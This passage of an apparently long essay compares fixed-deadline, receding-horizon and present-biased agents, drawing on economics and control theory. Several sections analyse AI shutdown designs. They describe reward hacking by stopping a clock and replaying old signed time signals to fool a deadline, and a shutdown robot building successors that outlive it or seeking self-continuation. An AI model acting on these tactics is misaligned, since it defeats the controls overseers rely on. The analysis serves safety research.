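A fixed-deadline agent would harm itself by setting its clock back. Suppose it changes its clock on Friday morning so that its later selves believe it is still Thursday. They will save resources for Saturday, which the present self does not count, just as a successor with too late a deadline would. The forum post similarly argues that an optimal agent would leave its clock alone, because it judges the change by its current goals.

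The argument fails if the agent's goal refers to the clock rather than the actual time. An agent that wants reward for as long as the clock shows a time before noon can stop the clock at 11:59 and collect reward indefinitely. When it can't tamper with the clock, it behaves like an agent that wants reward only until noon, so a developer could mistake one for the other.

The contributor who wanted to use deep-space probes to time a one-day AI also proposed a defence against forged dates. Developers would launch a probe ten years in advance with a secret key for signing its time signals, and the AI would accept only signals with a valid signature. The AI would also earn a reward for shutting itself down, and this reward would shrink slowly at first and then quickly. An AI only slightly more capable than a human would then lose reward by spending months on a plan to catch the probe.

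A signature proves that a signal came from the probe, but not that it is the latest one. An AI that wanted its clock to run slow could ignore new signals and keep presenting an old one, without breaking the cryptography or catching the probe. The defence is stronger against outsiders who want to deceive the AI by inventing a date.

### Influence after the deadline

A plain fixed-deadline agent has no preference about whether it is running after its deadline. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which explains why most goals give a machine a reason to stay on. In response, the forum post with the laundry robot proposes a robot that does its task today and must be off by the end of the day.

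The design has a task phase and then a second phase, each with its own rewards. Let *G* be the largest difference that the robot's behaviour can make to its total reward in the task phase. In the second phase, which may last only one step, a robot that has not shut down receives a penalty of *C* × *G*, where *C* is greater than 1. Every reward has a fixed date, so the robot's preferences are time-consistent.

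Suppose the robot's best plan leaves it running with probability *q*, and another plan is certain to shut it down. By switching to the certain plan, the robot would avoid an expected loss of *q* × *C* × *G* and give up at most *G*. It would switch if *q* were greater than 1/*C*, so *q* can be at most 1/*C*. With *C* = 1,000, the best plan fails to shut the robot down at most one time in a thousand.

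A commenter objected that the robot may be unable to tell whether the day is over or whether it has really shut down. It would then want to keep some control over the world after its apparent end, so that something could "swoop in" and finish the job, and a successor built for this purpose would need to outlast the robot.

The author answered that the proof assumes a plan that is certain to work, so the robot would need no insurance. Real machines have some probability *ε* of failing to shut down. The author guessed that building a successor to remove this risk would not be worthwhile if 1/*C* was larger than *ε*.

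That condition is too weak. Removing the risk is worth *ε* × *C* × *G* to the robot. If *ε* is one in a million and *C* is 1,000, this is a thousandth of *G*, or about 0.6 seconds of a ten-minute task. But if *C* is 900,000, it is nine-tenths of *G*, and the robot would give up nine minutes of folding to build the successor. The penalty must therefore be far smaller than the condition allows, which also weakens the guarantee of shutdown.

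The commenter also pointed out that a robot that finishes early has nothing else to do. Building a successor then doesn't reduce its reward, so even a tiny gain is reason enough to build one. The two agreed that the robot should perhaps aim for a result that is good enough instead of the best possible one. The author added that it could then use as little energy as possible. The energy rule needs such a threshold, because a robot that always sees some remaining risk never reaches the point where saving energy determines what it does.

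Another worry was that the robot might refuse to shut down in the hope of inventing a time machine and improving its past rewards. The author replied that the robot could gain at most *G* this way, which is less than the penalty for staying on.

A deadline without a penalty gives an agent less reason to make such arrangements, but uncertainty about the time restores some of that reason. An agent that thinks its day might not be over could leave a helper running to continue its task. Once the agent expects no other benefit from its resources, even a small chance that the helper's work counts would justify building the helper.

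### An AI that wants to be switched off

Some researchers have proposed making shutdown the AI's main goal. *Self-shutdown AI*, a forum post that won an honourable mention in a contest for alignment ideas, describes an AI on an isolated computer whose goal is to be off as soon as possible. A program will switch the AI off if it solves a protein design problem. The AI also has a button and a web address that trigger shutdown, and a list of people willing to help. If it escaped onto the internet, it could reach its goal with one web request, without first gathering resources.

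The proposal describes a case in which it fails. The AI doesn't know how to get itself shut down, so it builds a second AI to answer the question, and the second AI destroys the world while compiling an exhaustive answer. An AI in a hurry would prefer a helper that answered quickly, so this story requires the first AI to build carelessly or to lose control of what it builds. But the first AI has a reason to leave even a well-made helper running once it has its answer, because stopping the helper would take time and the first AI wants to be shut down immediately.

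Conitzer raises the related worry that an AI might launch other powerful systems before shutting down, to make sure the shutdown succeeds. He proposes putting the AI inside two nested enclosures. The inner one is weak enough for any AI with dangerous abilities to escape, and the outer one is as strong as possible. A simple, fast shutdown button sits just outside the inner enclosure. An AI that escapes can press it at once, so it has little reason to launch other systems first.

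The button must also switch the AI off, because an AI still running after pressing it might gather resources to make sure that the press had worked. Conitzer adds that an AI following evidential decision theory might first help similar AIs shut down, since this would be evidence that they would do the same for it. He suggests that a goal of shutting down without help from other AIs might prevent this.

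Goldstein and Robinson are more optimistic about insurance of this kind. An AI that is thinking can be certain that it exists, so it can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, and once it has shut down it can't act. It must therefore take any precautions beforehand. They argue that precautions against humanity would usually be self-defeating, since people might block the AI when a simple attempt at shutdown would have worked. This argument is weaker for an AI that wants only a temporary shutdown, which may set up defences to protect itself while it is off, especially if it has other goals to return to.

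The answer depends largely on what counts as being shut down. *Human Control* (2023), a formal study of the shutdown problem, counts a system as shut down only if all its sub-agents are too. An AI may decide to obey a shutdown instruction but be unable to shut down because it has already created sub-agents that will not stop, so the paper treats the decision and the shutdown separately.

An AI with this broader goal has a reason to build helpers it can stop, but the goal can become too broad. Goldstein and Robinson report a reviewer's suggestion that an AI which considered itself identical to all its copies might try to destroy the world to make sure none remained. A commenter on *Self-shutdown AI* also imagined an AI that destroys itself and anything that could recreate it. Limiting the goal to helpers the AI has started, and any that those helpers start, would give it a reason to build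 helpers that stop on time without giving it a reason to attack anyone else's.

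## What does research on people say about who binds themselves?

Real people who bind themselves usually do it to spend less, whereas the savers in the earlier examples would do it to make their later selves spend more. Economists usually explain people's choice with a different kind of short-sightedness, which gives the present extra weight but never ignores the future.

### An asset that takes time to sell

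*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) gives the present step a weight of 1 and a step *n* steps ahead a weight of *β* × *δ*ⁿ. The ordinary discount factor *δ* is usually close to 1, and *β*, which is between 0 and 1, lowers the weight of every step except the present one. Phelps and Pollak had used the same formula in 1968 for generations that care about their descendants. Laibson called it "quasi-hyperbolic" because it imitates hyperbolic discounting. Economists also call it present bias.

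Setting *β* = 0.4 and *δ* = 1 gives the weights from the fruit tree example, in which each self wants its successors to wait but will not wait itself. If *β* is 1, the formula gives exponential discounting and the conflict disappears.

Laibson's consumer foresees this conflict and can save in two assets that pay the same interest. One is liquid, so the consumer can spend it immediately. To get money from the other, the consumer must start selling it or borrowing against it one period ahead. Laibson compared assets of this second kind to the goose that laid golden eggs, because they bring large benefits over time but lose much of their value if the owner tries to cash them in at once.

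The delay restrains later selves because *β* affects only choices between the present and the future. If self 2 orders a sale, the money arrives at step 3, so self 2 can't spend it. When self 2 decides whether to sell now and get the money at step 3 or wait and get it at step 4, it is comparing two future steps, so it is as patient as self 1 was.

Laibson proves that, if wages do not vary too much, the game between the selves has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. From the second period on, each self spends all the cash it has, so its predecessor controls its spending by choosing how much to leave in liquid form. A self leaves no liquid savings if it expects its successor to spend too much, and keeps no savings in the slow asset if it expects its successor to spend too little.

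This control is incomplete because a self can't stop the next self from spending its own wage. Spending therefore rises and falls with wages, even if the consumer is wealthy. A contract that forced the next self to save part of its wage would solve this, but Laibson rules such contracts out because the next self would want to renegotiate and American courts generally do not enforce a penalty that exceeds the other party's loss.

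American households hold most of their wealth in forms that are hard to spend. Laibson counted over two-thirds of their $28.5 trillion of domestic assets at the end of 1994 as illiquid. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, report that in 2016 the median household aged 61 to 70 had a net worth of $209,227 but only $6,719 in net liquid assets. Present bias is one possible explanation, but they also describe a rival model by Kaplan and Violante in which households choose illiquid assets simply because these earn 6.29% a year after tax and inflation, while liquid ones lose 1.48%.

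Instant credit undoes the restraint by letting a self borrow against the slow asset and spend the money immediately. Laibson calculated the one-off payment that would persuade the present self to accept such credit. The payment is 1.6% of output if *β* = 0.8, 9% if *β* = 0.6 and 29.5% if *β* = 0.4. If *β* is close to zero, the present self would accept without payment because it wants to spend almost everything now.

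Laibson suggested that credit cards might have caused part of the fall in American saving. The share of families with a general-purpose card rose from 16% in 1970 to 54% in 1989, and the average personal saving rate fell from 7.3% in 1946–1984 to 5.3% in 1985–1994. The timing fits the model, but it can't separate the effect of credit cards from everything else that changed in those years.

### Two savers who want opposite things

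Suppose a present-biased saver with *β* = 1/2 and *δ* = 1 has 24 units to spend over three steps. The units earn no interest and utility is logarithmic, so each self's best plan divides its units in proportion to the weights it gives the steps. Self 1's weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so it plans to spend 12, 6 and 6. Self 2 inherits 12 units and has weights of 1 and 1/2, so it spends 8 and leaves 4. As in the cake example, self 1 would still spend 12 if it foresaw this but could not bind self 2.

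Self 1 can carry out its plan with Laibson's slow asset. It spends 12 units, keeps 6 liquid and puts 6 into the asset. Self 2 then has only 6 units to spend, because the proceeds from selling any of the asset don't arrive until step 3.

A receding-horizon saver with *H* = 2 starts with the same 24 units. Self 1 counts only steps 1 and 2, so it plans to spend 12 in each. Self 2 counts steps 2 and 3, so it splits the remaining 12 units equally. The saver ends up spending 12, 6 and 6, and self 1 wishes self 2 had spent more.

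| Saver | Self 1's plan | Outcome without binding | Units self 1 would give up to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased (*β* = 1/2) | 12, 6, 6 | 12, 8, 4 | 0.7 |
| Receding horizon (*H* = 2) | 12, 12, 0 | 12, 6, 6 | 7.0 |
| Fixed deadline after step 3 | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 0 |

Whether self 1 finds self 2 too impatient or too patient depends on how each weighs step 3 against step 2. The present-biased self 1 weighs the two steps equally, while self 2 gives step 3 half the weight of step 2, so self 1 finds self 2 too impatient. The receding-horizon self 1 gives step 3 no weight, while self 2 weighs the two steps equally, so self 1 finds self 2 too patient.

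The slow asset therefore doesn't help the receding-horizon saver, because it can only stop self 2 from spending, and self 2 already spends too little. Leaving everything liquid doesn't help either, because self 2 will save 6 units anyway. This saver needs something like the expiring vouchers described earlier, which self 2 must use by the end of step 2. The same vouchers would harm the present-biased saver, because self 2 would spend all 12 units and leave nothing for step 3.

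### People who plan a few years ahead

Some people seem to plan over a short period. In the 1992 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans aged fifty and over, 61% said that the next few years or a shorter period mattered most when they planned their saving and spending. Only 9% chose a period of more than ten years. The answers don't show whether people who chose shorter periods didn't care about later years or hadn't thought about them, which would be a planning limit.

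Caliendo and Aadland (2004), in *Short-term planning and the life-cycle consumption puzzle*, modelled a naive planner with a moving window who starts work at 25, retires at 65 and earns $40,000 a year. Every plan uses up all savings by the end of the window.

Interest is 6% and the worker discounts the future by 3% a year, so the best plan raises spending by 2% a year over the window. A worker with a ten-year window therefore starts by spending about $36,500 and saves the rest of the wage. Savings build up even though the worker always intends to spend them within ten years.

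When retirement falls within the planning window, the worker realises that the wage will stop and starts spending less. Spending over a lifetime therefore rises and then falls, as it does in household data. Wealth at retirement is $190,000 with a ten-year window, $315,000 with fifteen years and $445,000 with twenty.

The model matches the shape of the peak better than its timing. In the model, spending peaks when retirement enters the window, so a ten-year window puts the peak at 55. In household data, spending peaks at about 45 to 50, which would require a window of fifteen to twenty years. Few people in the survey reported a window that long.

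A worker like this may reach retirement with too little money. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed one remedy, the Save More Tomorrow programme, in which employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into a retirement account. They had mainly hyperbolic discounters in mind, who find it easier to agree to save later than to save now.

Cottle Hunt and Findley (2020), in *Short Planning Horizons and the Save More Tomorrow Program*, point out that in earlier models the programme did little or nothing for hyperbolic savers who could borrow freely. Those savers plan for their whole lives, so they count the money in the retirement account and offset it by saving less elsewhere or going into debt. A worker who plans only a few years ahead does not count money that will arrive later than that, and so has little to offset. With a five-year horizon, the worker starts to count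 the retirement savings at sixty, after they have built up.

Cottle Hunt and Findley measure the programme's benefit as the permanent rise in consumption that would be just as good. For a worker who plans five years ahead, the programme is worth 13% of lifetime consumption if there is no social security, 9% if it replaces social security and 3% if it is added to it. The gain can reach 50% for a worker who plans only one year ahead, but is about 1% for one who plans fifteen years ahead.

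These gains are measured over the worker's whole life, but the worker plans only for the years within their window. A thirty-year-old with a five-year window loses spending money to the programme and gets nothing back within the window, so joining is a mistake if only those five years count. Cottle Hunt and Findley avoid this problem by assuming that employers enrol workers automatically.

Ericson and Laibson report that about 90% of employees belong to an American 401(k) retirement plan after a year if their employer enrols them by default, compared with about 40% if they have to sign up. Under default enrolment the employer does the binding, so high membership does not show that workers want to bind themselves.

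Whether the programme is an improvement depends on which self's weights count. Ericson and Laibson note that economists often judge present-biased people by their long-run preferences, with *β* set to 1. Others count a change as an improvement only if it leaves no self worse off. Under that rule, the thirty-year-old could veto the programme even though the same person would be glad of it at sixty.

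*To Plan, or Not to Plan?* (Cottle Hunt, Neumuller and Shivdasani, 2022) cites a 2009 paper by Findley and Caliendo among those finding that social security can make people with short planning horizons better off. In these models the planning horizon is fixed, so a pension can't change how far ahead people plan.

In Cottle Hunt and colleagues' model, households choose at each age how many years ahead to plan, and planning each additional year takes effort. Young households plan about 25 years ahead on average. As they age, they shorten their plans to leave out retirement, because including years without a wage would mean cutting their spending now.

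Suppose a household plans 25 years ahead at age 40 and 24 years ahead at 41. Both plans end at 65, so the household behaves like a fixed-deadline agent and carries out its plan. If it plans 24 years ahead again at 42, the end moves to 66 and it has to make a new plan. Households in the model go through periods of both kinds and do not foresee the changes. On average, they reach retirement with just over half the wealth they would have had if they had always planned to the end of their lives.

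Social security makes these households worse off because it pays a lower return than private saving and leads young households to plan less far ahead.

### Do people choose to bind themselves?

People change their minds in the way present bias predicts. Ericson and Laibson describe an experiment by Read and Van Leeuwen, who asked people to choose a snack for the following week and unexpectedly let them choose again when the day came. Among people who made both choices after lunch, 26% chose an unhealthy snack in advance and 70% chose one on the day.

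To see whether people would guard against such reversals, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, let some students set their own due dates. (These dates applied to pieces of work, whereas a fixed-deadline agent's deadline applies to what the agent cares about.) The 99 students were professionals who had to write three short papers for a one-semester course. One section of 48 had evenly spaced due dates. The other 51 students could choose any dates up to the last class, but each day past a chosen date would lower the paper's grade by 1%.

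A student without self-control problems had no reason to choose an early deadline, because the instructor gave no feedback before the end of the course and anyone could hand in a paper early without promising to. Yet only 27% of students chose the last day for all three papers. The average deadlines were 42, 26 and 10 days before the end of the course. Students in a pilot study who had only one paper to write also chose a deadline about 42 days before the end, so a preference for spreading out work does not explain the result.

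The students with evenly spaced dates got higher average grades than those who set their own, 88.8 compared with 85.7, and did better on a final project. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they need deadlines but set them badly. However, they compared two whole sections of the course rather than assigning students individually. Ericson and Laibson add that students who chose later dates may have accepted lower grades in exchange for more freedom in the rest of their lives.

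A second study randomly assigned 60 people to three groups. Each person had three weeks to proofread three texts containing 100 errors each, earning 10 cents per error found and losing a dollar per day of delay. People with weekly deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own deadlines came second, and those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest.

This result did not replicate. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2024) describes a new version of the proofreading study with 120 people and twice the pay. Due dates made no significant difference to the number of errors found, delays or earnings. Only 54 people submitted all three texts, whereas everyone in the original study did.

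The researchers also compared the new data with the original data, which one of the original authors had given them. In the new study, people who found many errors in one text also found many in the others, but there is little sign of this in the original data. In the new study, 145 of 162 reports of time worked ended in 0 or 5, as one would expect of estimates. In the original data only 38 of 180 did, about as many as chance would produce. *Psychological Science*, which had published the original, published the replication in 2026.

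The demand for deadlines did replicate. Of the 40 people who could set their own dates, 37 set them for the first two texts and 35 for the third. But the dates they chose differed a lot between sessions. In a Friday session, people set the first date almost 13 days before the end on average, while in a session the following Tuesday they set it fewer than 5 days before. The same two people ran both sessions in the same way.

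Other experiments found that people wanted deadlines that did not help them. Bisin and Hyndman gave students tasks that earned nothing if unfinished and could not be submitted late. Many students set themselves deadlines, but these did not raise completion rates. The replication's explanation is that people put off the work until shortly before the deadline and then found that it took longer than they had expected. A strict deadline takes away the extra time in which such a person might have finished.

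Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered savers accounts that locked their money away, and Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers contracts that would cost them money if they failed to quit. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger let people commit to the amount of tedious work they had planned. Ericson and Laibson count these among the experiments in which some people chose a pure commitment, which restricted their options and brought no other reward.

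Schilbach studied rickshaw drivers in India, many of whom drank heavily. About a third of the drivers gave up roughly 10% of their daily income for a week so that certain payments would depend on passing an alcohol test, even though they could have had those payments without a test.

### Why do so few people pay for it?

Schilbach's drivers are unusual. According to Ericson and Laibson, people in experiments often accept a free commitment, but the typical participant will pay nothing for one. Pure commitments are also rare in ordinary markets. For example, few people use alarm clocks that roll away from the bed or programs that block distracting websites.

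One reason more people don't bind themselves may be that they don't expect to need to. In a study by Augenblick and Rabin, people's choices about tedious work implied a *β* of about 0.8, while their predictions of their own later choices implied a *β* close to 1. Wong asked students when they ought to start preparing for an examination and when they thought they would. They expected to start about two and a half days later than they should, and actually started about two days later than they expected. Fedyk found that people predict other people's procrastination much more accurately than their own. Ericson and Laibson suspect that wishful thinking is part of the explanation.

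Even with perfect foresight, a saver with mild present bias would also have reason to pay only a little to bind a successor. The saver with 24 units would give up 0.7 of a unit, or 3%, if *β* = 1/2, but only about 0.09 of a unit if *β* = 0.8. In the second case, an unbound self 2 would spend 8.2 units instead of the 7.4 that self 1 prefers, which hardly matters to self 1. More steps would change these figures, but even small fees or a slight loss of flexibility could easily make a lock leave the saver worse off.

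A person who underestimates the bias may also choose a commitment that is too weak. Suppose the saver's *β* is 1/2, but self 1 believes that self 2's will be 0.8. Self 1 signs a contract that charges self 2 a fee for spending more than 6 of its 12 units. Self 1 calculates that any fee above 0.08 of a unit will be enough, and chooses 0.1 because a high fee would hurt in an emergency. But only a fee of at least 0.67 would stop the real self 2. So self 2 pays the 0.1, spends 7.9 and leaves 4.0, and the saver would have been better off without the contract.

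Ericson and Laibson suggest further reasons for the weak demand for commitment. Commitments such as personal trainers can be expensive to provide. Many people already get some commitment from employers, who set deadlines and run pension plans. Others may control themselves with private rules, such as the bargains between successive selves that Ainslie described.

A wish for commitment also doesn't prove that a person's selves disagree. In "temptation" models, the person's preferences are time-consistent, but resisting a tempting option is unpleasant. Someone might pay to keep ice cream out of the house to avoid having to resist it, even though they would never have eaten it. A present-biased person would pay only if they would otherwise eat the ice cream.

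In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, Shefrin (2025) argues that the game between successive selves describes people poorly because it assumes that each self quickly and effortlessly works out its best move. He thinks the evidence better supports a model he and Thaler proposed in 1981, in which a far-sighted "planner" and a short-sighted "doer" compete within the person at the same moment.

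### What carries over to artificial agents?

The arithmetic of the two savers applies to any agent with those weights, so looking at what people do isn't enough to predict how an artificial agent would bind its successor. A present-biased agent might welcome a waiting period before it can use its resources, just as people use retirement accounts. An agent with a moving window would have no use for a waiting period and might look for a way to use up its resources.

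An artificial agent could also misjudge its later selves, though not necessarily for the same reasons people do. People have to guess what they will choose later, but a program could run a copy of itself with the clock set forward and observe what the copy chose.

People also need a commitment device that fits the direction of their conflict, whereas a program that can rewrite its own weights can give self 2 the weights self 1 has now. With those weights, the present-biased self 2 would spend 6 and 6, and the receding-horizon self 2 would spend all 12 at step 2.

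For the same reason, the weak demand for commitment among people is poor evidence of how eagerly an artificial agent would bind itself. People may pay little because their bias is mild, because they do not anticipate it or because the available devices are clumsy. In the example with 24 units, the receding-horizon saver would give up ten times as much as the present-biased one, and a program with access to its own code might be able to bind itself while giving up almost nothing.

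Shefrin's criticism of the game between selves also rests on how human minds work. People do not calculate a subgame-perfect equilibrium before buying ice cream, but an engineer could write a program that does so before each action. The game would then describe the program's actual computation.

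## What if the short horizon is only a limit on planning?

Engineers usually make a machine look only a few steps ahead to save computation. Such a machine can behave exactly like a receding-horizon agent even though its makers care about everything that happens later. But a machine with limited planning and an agent that cares only about the near future call for opposite successors.

### Planning again at every step

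Engineers call the usual method receding-horizon control or model predictive control. According to Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, the engineer would really like to minimise a cost over an unlimited future, but that problem is usually intractable. The controller therefore solves a series of smaller problems. At each step, it does the following:

1. It measures the current state of the system.
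2. It uses a model of the system to find the best sequence of actions for the next *H* steps.
3. It carries out the first action in the sequence.
4. It discards the other actions and starts again, with the window one step further on.

Chemical engineers developed the method in the 1970s. Chemical processes change slowly, so the computers of the time could solve each problem quickly enough. Engineers could also write safety limits, such as a maximum temperature, directly into each problem. Robots now solve such problems tens or hundreds of times per second.

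The system's actual path can differ from every plan. A gust of wind or an error in the model may push a drone off its planned path, and the next plan corrects for it. But the path can differ even if the model is perfect and nothing unexpected happens, because each plan includes a step that the previous one left out. A fixed-deadline agent also corrects for gusts of wind, but it does not change its plan when nothing unexpected happens.

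Ignoring the steps after the window can be dangerous. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a cart that moves towards a wall at 1 metre per second and can slow down by at most 2 metres per second each second, so it needs 0.25 metres to stop. Suppose the controller prefers to keep moving and plans only 0.2 seconds ahead. The cart covers 0.2 metres in that time, so the wall does not affect any plan until it is less than 0.2 metres away. By then the cart cannot stop, however often the controller replans.

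The engineer can fix this without lengthening the window by adding a terminal constraint, which restricts how a plan may end. For the cart, every plan must end at a speed low enough for it to stop in the distance that is left. Lee explains that this keeps working because, after each action, the controller can keep the rest of its old plan and add one more step of safe behaviour, here braking. It therefore always has an acceptable plan, as long as the model is exact and the wall stays where it is.

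A terminal cost works in a similar way, by adding a penalty to each plan based on the state in which the plan leaves the system. In Lee's example, an error grows by a constant factor at each step unless the controller corrects it, and corrections are penalized. Suppose the error doubles at each step. A controller with a one-step window cannot change the present error and does not count the next one, so it does nothing and the error keeps doubling.

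Now suppose that a correction costs the square of its size, and that the engineer adds a charge of *s* times the square of the error left at the end of the step. By Lee's formula, the error is then multiplied by 2/(1 + *s*) at each step, so it stays the same when *s* = 1 and halves when *s* = 3. If the present error also costs the square of its size, the total future cost of a remaining error is about 4.24 times its square. Setting *s* to this value makes the one-step controller choose the same corrections as a controller with unlimited foresight. However, Lee warns that a large charge alone does not guarantee stability in more complicated systems.

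A longer planning window also helps. *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method* (Breiten and Pfeiffer, 2018) proves that, for one class of problems, the controller's actions approach the exact solution exponentially fast as the window grows. In these problems the best path stays close to a steady state most of the time, so looking further ahead soon adds very little.

A terminal cost makes sense only if somebody cares about what happens after the window. A receding-horizon agent gives those steps a weight of zero, so its correct terminal cost is also zero.

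### A window that shrinks

Engineers often use shrinking-horizon control for tasks that end at a known time. *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020) describes it as a short algorithm. The controller starts with a window of length *H* that reaches the end of the task. At each step it carries out the first action of its best plan, measures the new state and reduces *H* by one, until *H* is zero. A fixed-deadline agent has the same shrinking windows.

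The paper explains that traditional receding-horizon control keeps *H* constant because it assumes the problem never ends. An engineer therefore chooses between the two methods based on whether the task has an end, and either method can serve someone who cares about the whole task.

The controller can also choose its own deadline. In an example from *A software framework for embedded nonlinear model predictive control* (2018), the controller has to bring a moving object to rest at a target, and the time remaining is one of the variables it optimises. It starts with 6 units of time and quickly cuts this to about 3.5. The weights in the problem determine how it trades speed against energy.

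### Two savers who spend the same

Behaviour reveals little about the reason for a short window, as the saver with 27 units shows. Suppose one saver cares equally about nine steps but can plan only three steps ahead, and places no value on what is left at the end of a plan. As before, utility is logarithmic. This saver first plans to spend 9, 9 and 9. But it replans at every step, so it spends 9, 6, 4, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2, and then 0.8 at each of the last three steps, when its plans reach the ninth step.

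A second saver cares only about a moving window of three steps. If there is nothing to spend money on after step 9, it spends the same amounts as the first, so an observer who saw only the spending could not tell them apart.

But they would choose different successors. Suppose each saver has spent 9 units at step 1 and can hand the other 18 to a successor. The table gives the total that would be just as good for the saver if spread evenly over the steps they care about.

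| Successor | Spends from step 2 | Worth to the saver who cares about three steps | Worth to the saver who cares about nine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after step 3 | 9, 9, then nothing | 27 | 0 |
| Plans three steps ahead, as before | 6, 4, 2.7, … | 18 | 18.3 |
| Plans to the end of step 9 | 2.25 at every step | 10.7 | 23.6 |

In the earlier savings example, the saver who cares about three steps wants a successor that stops. The saver with limited foresight wants one that plans further ahead, and does worst of the three with the successor that stops.

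A terminal value would also help this saver. If the saver counted the true worth of the units left after its three-step plan, it would spend 3 units at every step, which is its best plan for the nine steps.

### When later revisions are improvements

A receding-horizon agent regrets in advance that its later selves will change its plan, but an agent with limited foresight may welcome the same changes. Cohen and Elliott formalize this for investors who judge their portfolios at a moving horizon. They call a decision "dependable" if, valued today over the whole period, the course the investor ends up following is worth at least as much as the plan chosen today.

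In their example, an investor can hold an asset for up to three periods but looks only two periods ahead. Each outcome has a probability of one half:

- In the first period, the asset gains 1 or loses 0.1.
- In the second, it gains 0.1 or loses 10.
- In the third, it gains 100 or loses 0.1.

The investor scores plans with a formula that penalises risk and gives holding nothing a score of 0. At the start, only the first two periods count, so the investor plans to sell after the first, which scores 0.19. After that period, the window includes the possible gain of 100, so the investor keeps the asset to the end.

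Over all three periods, holding the asset scores 0.47, better than the original plan, but over the first two alone it scores −2.49. An investor who cared about all three periods but could see only two would therefore welcome the revision, while one who cared only about the first two would want to commit their later self to selling.

Cohen and Elliott prove that such decisions are dependable if the investor can always quit at the horizon. Tomorrow the investor can still follow any plan to sell by today's horizon, and can also consider plans that last one period longer. Tomorrow's choice is therefore at least as good as today's plan, and so is each later revision.

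The controller of a fast-moving cart cannot quit at the end of its planning horizon, because the cart will still be moving. Its later plans may be worse than it predicted earlier, so it needs a terminal constraint.

The proof also assumes a final date. Without one, an agent can end up with nothing even if each revision raises the reward it expects, as happens to the naive agent that waits forever for the growing prize.

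Dependable decisions can also be poor. The saver who cares about nine steps does better than its plan to spend everything by step 3, but it still ends up with the equivalent of 18.3 units when it could have had 27.

### Patient agents who look impatient

Foresight usually fades with distance instead of stopping at a particular step. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model agents who value all dates equally but must estimate future rewards by simulating them mentally. These estimates are right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with the delay. The agent combines each estimate with its general expectation for rewards of that kind, and relies more on that expectation when the estimate is noisier.

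Suppose its general expectation is zero. On average, the agent then judges a reward that is *t* steps away to be worth its true value multiplied by

*D*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + variance of the noise at *t* / variance of the rewards).

This factor looks like a discount, although the agent doesn't discount anything. If the variance of the noise is proportional to the delay, the factor becomes 1/(1 + *αt*), the formula for hyperbolic discounting, where *α* is the variance the noise gains per step divided by the variance of the rewards.

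The formula can also produce a moving window. If an agent could foresee the next *H* steps perfectly and knew nothing about later ones, *D*(*t*) would be 1 inside the window and 0 beyond it, the same weights a receding-horizon agent uses. If the agent's general expectation were not zero, it would fill the unseen future with an average value, which would act as a terminal cost.

Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the model with a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving now would mean a loss of 2, and hitting the pothole would mean a loss of 4. Most potholes are small, with an average loss of 1, and the noise in the driver's forecast has nine times the variance of the losses from potholes. The driver's estimate therefore moves only a tenth of the way from 1 to 4, to 1.3, and the driver drives on. The driver cares about the damage and would have swerved if its size had been clear in time.

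These agents also change their minds predictably. With *α* = 1, they behave on average like the AGI in Miller and Yampolskiy's example, which on Monday prefers the 30 on Wednesday to the 16 on Tuesday, but on Tuesday takes the 16.

Miller and Yampolskiy's AGI would want to prevent this reversal, but an agent with noisy foresight would not. On Tuesday it will have the same goal and a clearer view of Wednesday's reward, so on Monday it expects to do at least as well by leaving the choice open. An outsider who knew the true values would say that the agent was right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, but the agent cannot know in advance which of its revisions will be mistakes.

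Gabaix and Laibson suggest that this may explain why people buy so few commitment devices. It cannot be the whole explanation, because some people, such as Schilbach's rickshaw drivers, do pay to restrict themselves. Gabaix and Laibson accept that imperfect foresight exists alongside present bias and other causes of impatience.

If impatience comes from poor foresight, better foresight should reduce it. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen, but hardly at all when the same choice was presented as foraging. Liebman and Luttmer taught older American workers how their social security payments would grow if they retired later. A year later, the share still working was four percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Both results fit the model, although the lesson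 could also have worked by correcting false beliefs about the rules.

A second prediction is harder to explain by impatience. When an agent expects positive rewards on average, a reward that is positive but below average looks better from a distance. If the average is 1 and *α* = 0.1, a reward worth 0.5 seems worth 0.75 from ten steps away, whereas an agent that discounted the future would value it at less than 0.5.

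### A lock or a longer view

The two kinds of agent can behave identically, so a tester could try to tell them apart by offering them changes to their own future choices. One offer is a lock that forces the agent's later selves to carry out its present plan, and the other, made separately, is a longer look-ahead. The table shows how many of its 27 units each saver would give up for each offer at step 1.

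| Saver | For a lock on its present plan | For a look-ahead of nine steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about a moving window, sophisticated | up to 9 | 0 |
| Cares about a moving window, naive | 0 | 0 |
| Cares about nine steps, plans three ahead | 0 | up to 8.7 |

The saver with limited foresight would in fact pay to avoid the lock, because its present plan leaves nothing for steps 4 to 9.

Offering only the lock would not distinguish an agent with limited foresight from a naive receding-horizon agent, because both refuse it. The naive agent refuses because it expects its later selves to follow the plan anyway. Gabaix and Laibson note that their agents act just like naive hyperbolic discounters. Offering a longer look-ahead as well would tell the two apart, since only the agent with limited foresight has any use for it.

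A sophisticated receding-horizon agent may still sometimes want to see beyond its window. In the growing-prize example, it had to reason back from a last chance far beyond its window to predict whether its next self would wait. The tester can remove this motive by offering a single choice with no later decisions, such as one between a reward now and an unknown reward after the window. A receding-horizon agent would not give up anything to learn about the later reward.

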